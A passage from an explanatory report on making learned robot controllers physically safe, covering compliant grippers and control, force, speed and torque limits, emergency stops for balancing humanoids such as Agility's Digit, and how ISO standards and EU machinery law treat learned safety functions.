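With 10 kg moving at 0.25 m/s, the rigid gripper hits with a peak force of 177 N and the soft one with 35 N. But the soft gripper needs about 17 mm of travel to absorb the impact. If it can compress by only 10 mm, the peak force rises to 146 N, which removes most of the benefit. Softness also reduces precision, since a half-kilogram object would make this gripper sag by about 2.5 mm.

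Software can make a robot arm yield like a spring when it meets resistance. *TDC* (2026) explains that researchers have deployed simulation-trained policies that command only positions alongside compliant controllers, which allows safe contact without an accurate contact simulation. The compliance is typically fixed and the same in every direction, which is awkward for tasks such as wiping a table, where the arm should yield downwards but hold its course sideways. *TDC* instead has the policy predict the direction of the compliance, while a person sets its magnitude. This makes the arm more capable, but part of the protection then depends on the learned policy. Unlike rubber, a software spring also needs sensors and motors that respond in time.

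### Limits on force, speed and torque

A torque limit restricts how hard a joint can push. If a joint may exert 30 newton metres beyond what it needs to hold the arm up, it can press with 50 N at a point 0.6 m away. At 0.3 m it can press with 100 N, so a limit that looks safe at the fingertips may not be safe near the elbow.

A force limit protects someone the arm is pinning against a wall, but it does little to reduce the initial impact, because a moving arm already has kinetic energy when it makes contact. A 10 kg mass carries 5 J at 1 m/s and about 0.3 J at 0.25 m/s, so reducing the impact requires a speed limit. A force limit also needs a way to detect contact, either with a force sensor or by comparing motor currents with those expected for free movement, and the arm keeps pushing until the detector responds.

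How well a speed or torque limit protects depends on where it is enforced. Penalizing excessive speed during training only makes it less likely, and in trials by Abbas and colleagues, the safety-trained policy broke the arm's speed limit more often than the ordinary policy did. A limit in the motor drive or a separate safety controller holds whatever the policy outputs. The simulator should include the same limit so the policy trains with it. On a walking robot, a low torque limit can be dangerous if it prevents the robot from catching itself after a stumble.

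### Stopping a robot that has to balance

The two main kinds of emergency stop are category 0, which cuts power to the motors immediately, and category 1, which stops the machine under power and then cuts power. A category 0 stop is usually safe for an arm that is bolted to the floor and has brakes that lock when the power goes.

Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* points out that an emergency stop can be worse than the original hazard for a walking humanoid, because the robot falls. A 60 kg humanoid with its centre of mass 0.9 m above the floor releases up to 530 J in a fall, over 100 times the kinetic energy of a 10 kg arm moving at 1 m/s. If the robot topples without crumpling, it can also hit someone standing nearly its own height away, so the distance margin has to include that height.

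Agility Robotics met this problem with Digit, its humanoid warehouse robot. According to its *Built for the Real World*, the company first put the safety controller outside the robot, and the robot would fall if it lost communication with the controller. The company then added an onboard safety controller, separate from the main control system, and a category 1 stop. heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* explains that this stop keeps the motors powered until the robot has come to a safe halt.

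A category 1 stop solves the problem only if something can still balance the robot. If the learned policy does the balancing, the stop depends on the component it is supposed to guard against. An independent controller can order a halt, but it can't carry one out through a policy that can no longer balance the robot. Engineers could give the robot a second, simpler balance controller, or have it move to a posture that needs no power. Agility seems to favour the second approach. In September 2026 it unveiled a humanoid for work close to people (*Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People*, Claims Journal, 2026), and *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear When You Come Close* (Tangermann, 2026) describes how the robot drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner.

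The time a robot takes to kneel increases the separation distance it needs. Suppose a humanoid walking at 1 m/s needs one second to halt and another to kneel. A person covers 3.36 m during those two seconds and the 0.1 s reaction time. With the sensing terms unchanged, the robot has to react when the person is 4.9 m away, more than twice the distance for the arm. Around a blind corner, the sensor may not detect a person that far away.

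### Standards for industrial and balancing robots

ISO (2025) published the current ISO 10218-1 in February 2025. It covers the design of industrial robots and excludes consumer products, medical robots and service robots that the public can reach. Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit* (2025) describes it as the first major revision since 2011. Functional safety concerns how reliably a protective function, such as a speed limit or a stop, works when needed. The standard's scope statement doesn't mention learned controllers or simulation. The simplest way to use a learned policy under such a standard is probably to let it choose the movements and leave the protective functions to conventional, separately tested parts.

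ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of a robot that moves around, according to a proposal published by BSI, the British standards body. The existing standard for driverless trucks excludes balancing robots. The new standard it proposes, ISO 25785-1, will cover industrial robots that need active control to stay upright and "could become unstable in the absence of power", in the words of ISO's draft scope. It won't cover robots used in homes or in places open to the public.

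ISO 25785-1 was still a committee draft under consultation in June 2026. Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the work, gives a three-year timeline from July 2025 in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026), which points to publication around mid-2028. The working group aims to define safety outcomes and let manufacturers choose how to achieve them. If it keeps to that, the standard may not prescribe how to train or validate a learned balance controller. Service robots come under ISO 13482, whose revision had reached ISO's final approval phase by June 2026.

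### What European law asks of learned controllers

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027, and an older directive remains in force until then. The regulation exempts machines built specially for research and used temporarily in laboratories, so it wouldn't apply to many of the hardware trials described earlier.

Several of its requirements affect balancing robots. An emergency stop must act as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks", and it may trigger protective movements where necessary, which seems to allow a controlled kneel. Loss of power must not lead to a hazardous situation. After a normal stop, the machine must cut the energy supply to the motors, so a humanoid first has to reach a posture it can hold without power. The motors may stay powered during a stop for operational reasons if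 the machine monitors and maintains the stop.

The rules for a learned controller depend mainly on whether it performs a safety function. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* explains that an independent body must assess systems in the strictest category, which covers machine-learning systems that perform a safety function and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". A policy that only moves boxes, behind conventional limits and stops, would probably fall outside this category, but a learned safety filter that keeps the robot away from people might fall inside it.

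The uncertainty arises because the regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, asks whether the term covers only systems that keep learning after deployment, or also networks that engineers train beforehand and then freeze. Most deployed systems are frozen, including nearly every simulation-trained policy that runs zero-shot, so the answer determines whether the term covers them.

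Rules are tighter for robots that keep learning after deployment. The manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment, and neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even during a learning phase. A self-evolving system must also stay within its defined task and movement space. Software that performs a safety function must record its safety decisions, and the data must be kept for a year. A robot that adapts its policy could comply if fixed limits, set outside the policy, restrict everything it can learn to do.

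Simulation can count as evidence, but it is unlikely to be enough alone. The manufacturer's technical file must include the results of design calculations, tests, inspections and examinations. For autonomous machines whose safety depends on sensor data, it must also describe, where appropriate, the development, testing and validation processes. Neither requirement mentions simulation, but simulated trials could reasonably fall under either. In an EU type-examination, one of the routes to approval, an independent body must also examine a physical specimen and carry out or commission appropriate tests. The provisions don't set a number of trials, a maximum failure rate or a measure of how closely a simulator must match the robot.

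Approval under this route lasts at most five years. The manufacturer must report any modification that may affect compliance and obtain additional approval for it. Retraining a network that performs a safety function would presumably count as such a modification, so a method that updates the network every few weeks would need a way to fit its own tests into the approval process.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment in force since July 2026, removes most machinery from the full high-risk regime of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission must add corresponding, more detailed requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery standards for AI exist, manufacturers can rely on standards adopted under the AI Act. The effect will depend on what the Commission writes, according to *Machinery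 Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) by EUROGIP, a French occupational-safety body.

China is at an earlier stage. In *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) reported for the state news agency Xinhua that on 2 December 2026 the industry ministry announced a consultation on whether to begin drafting mandatory national standards for humanoids, including one on mechanical safety. The consultation runs until 9 December.
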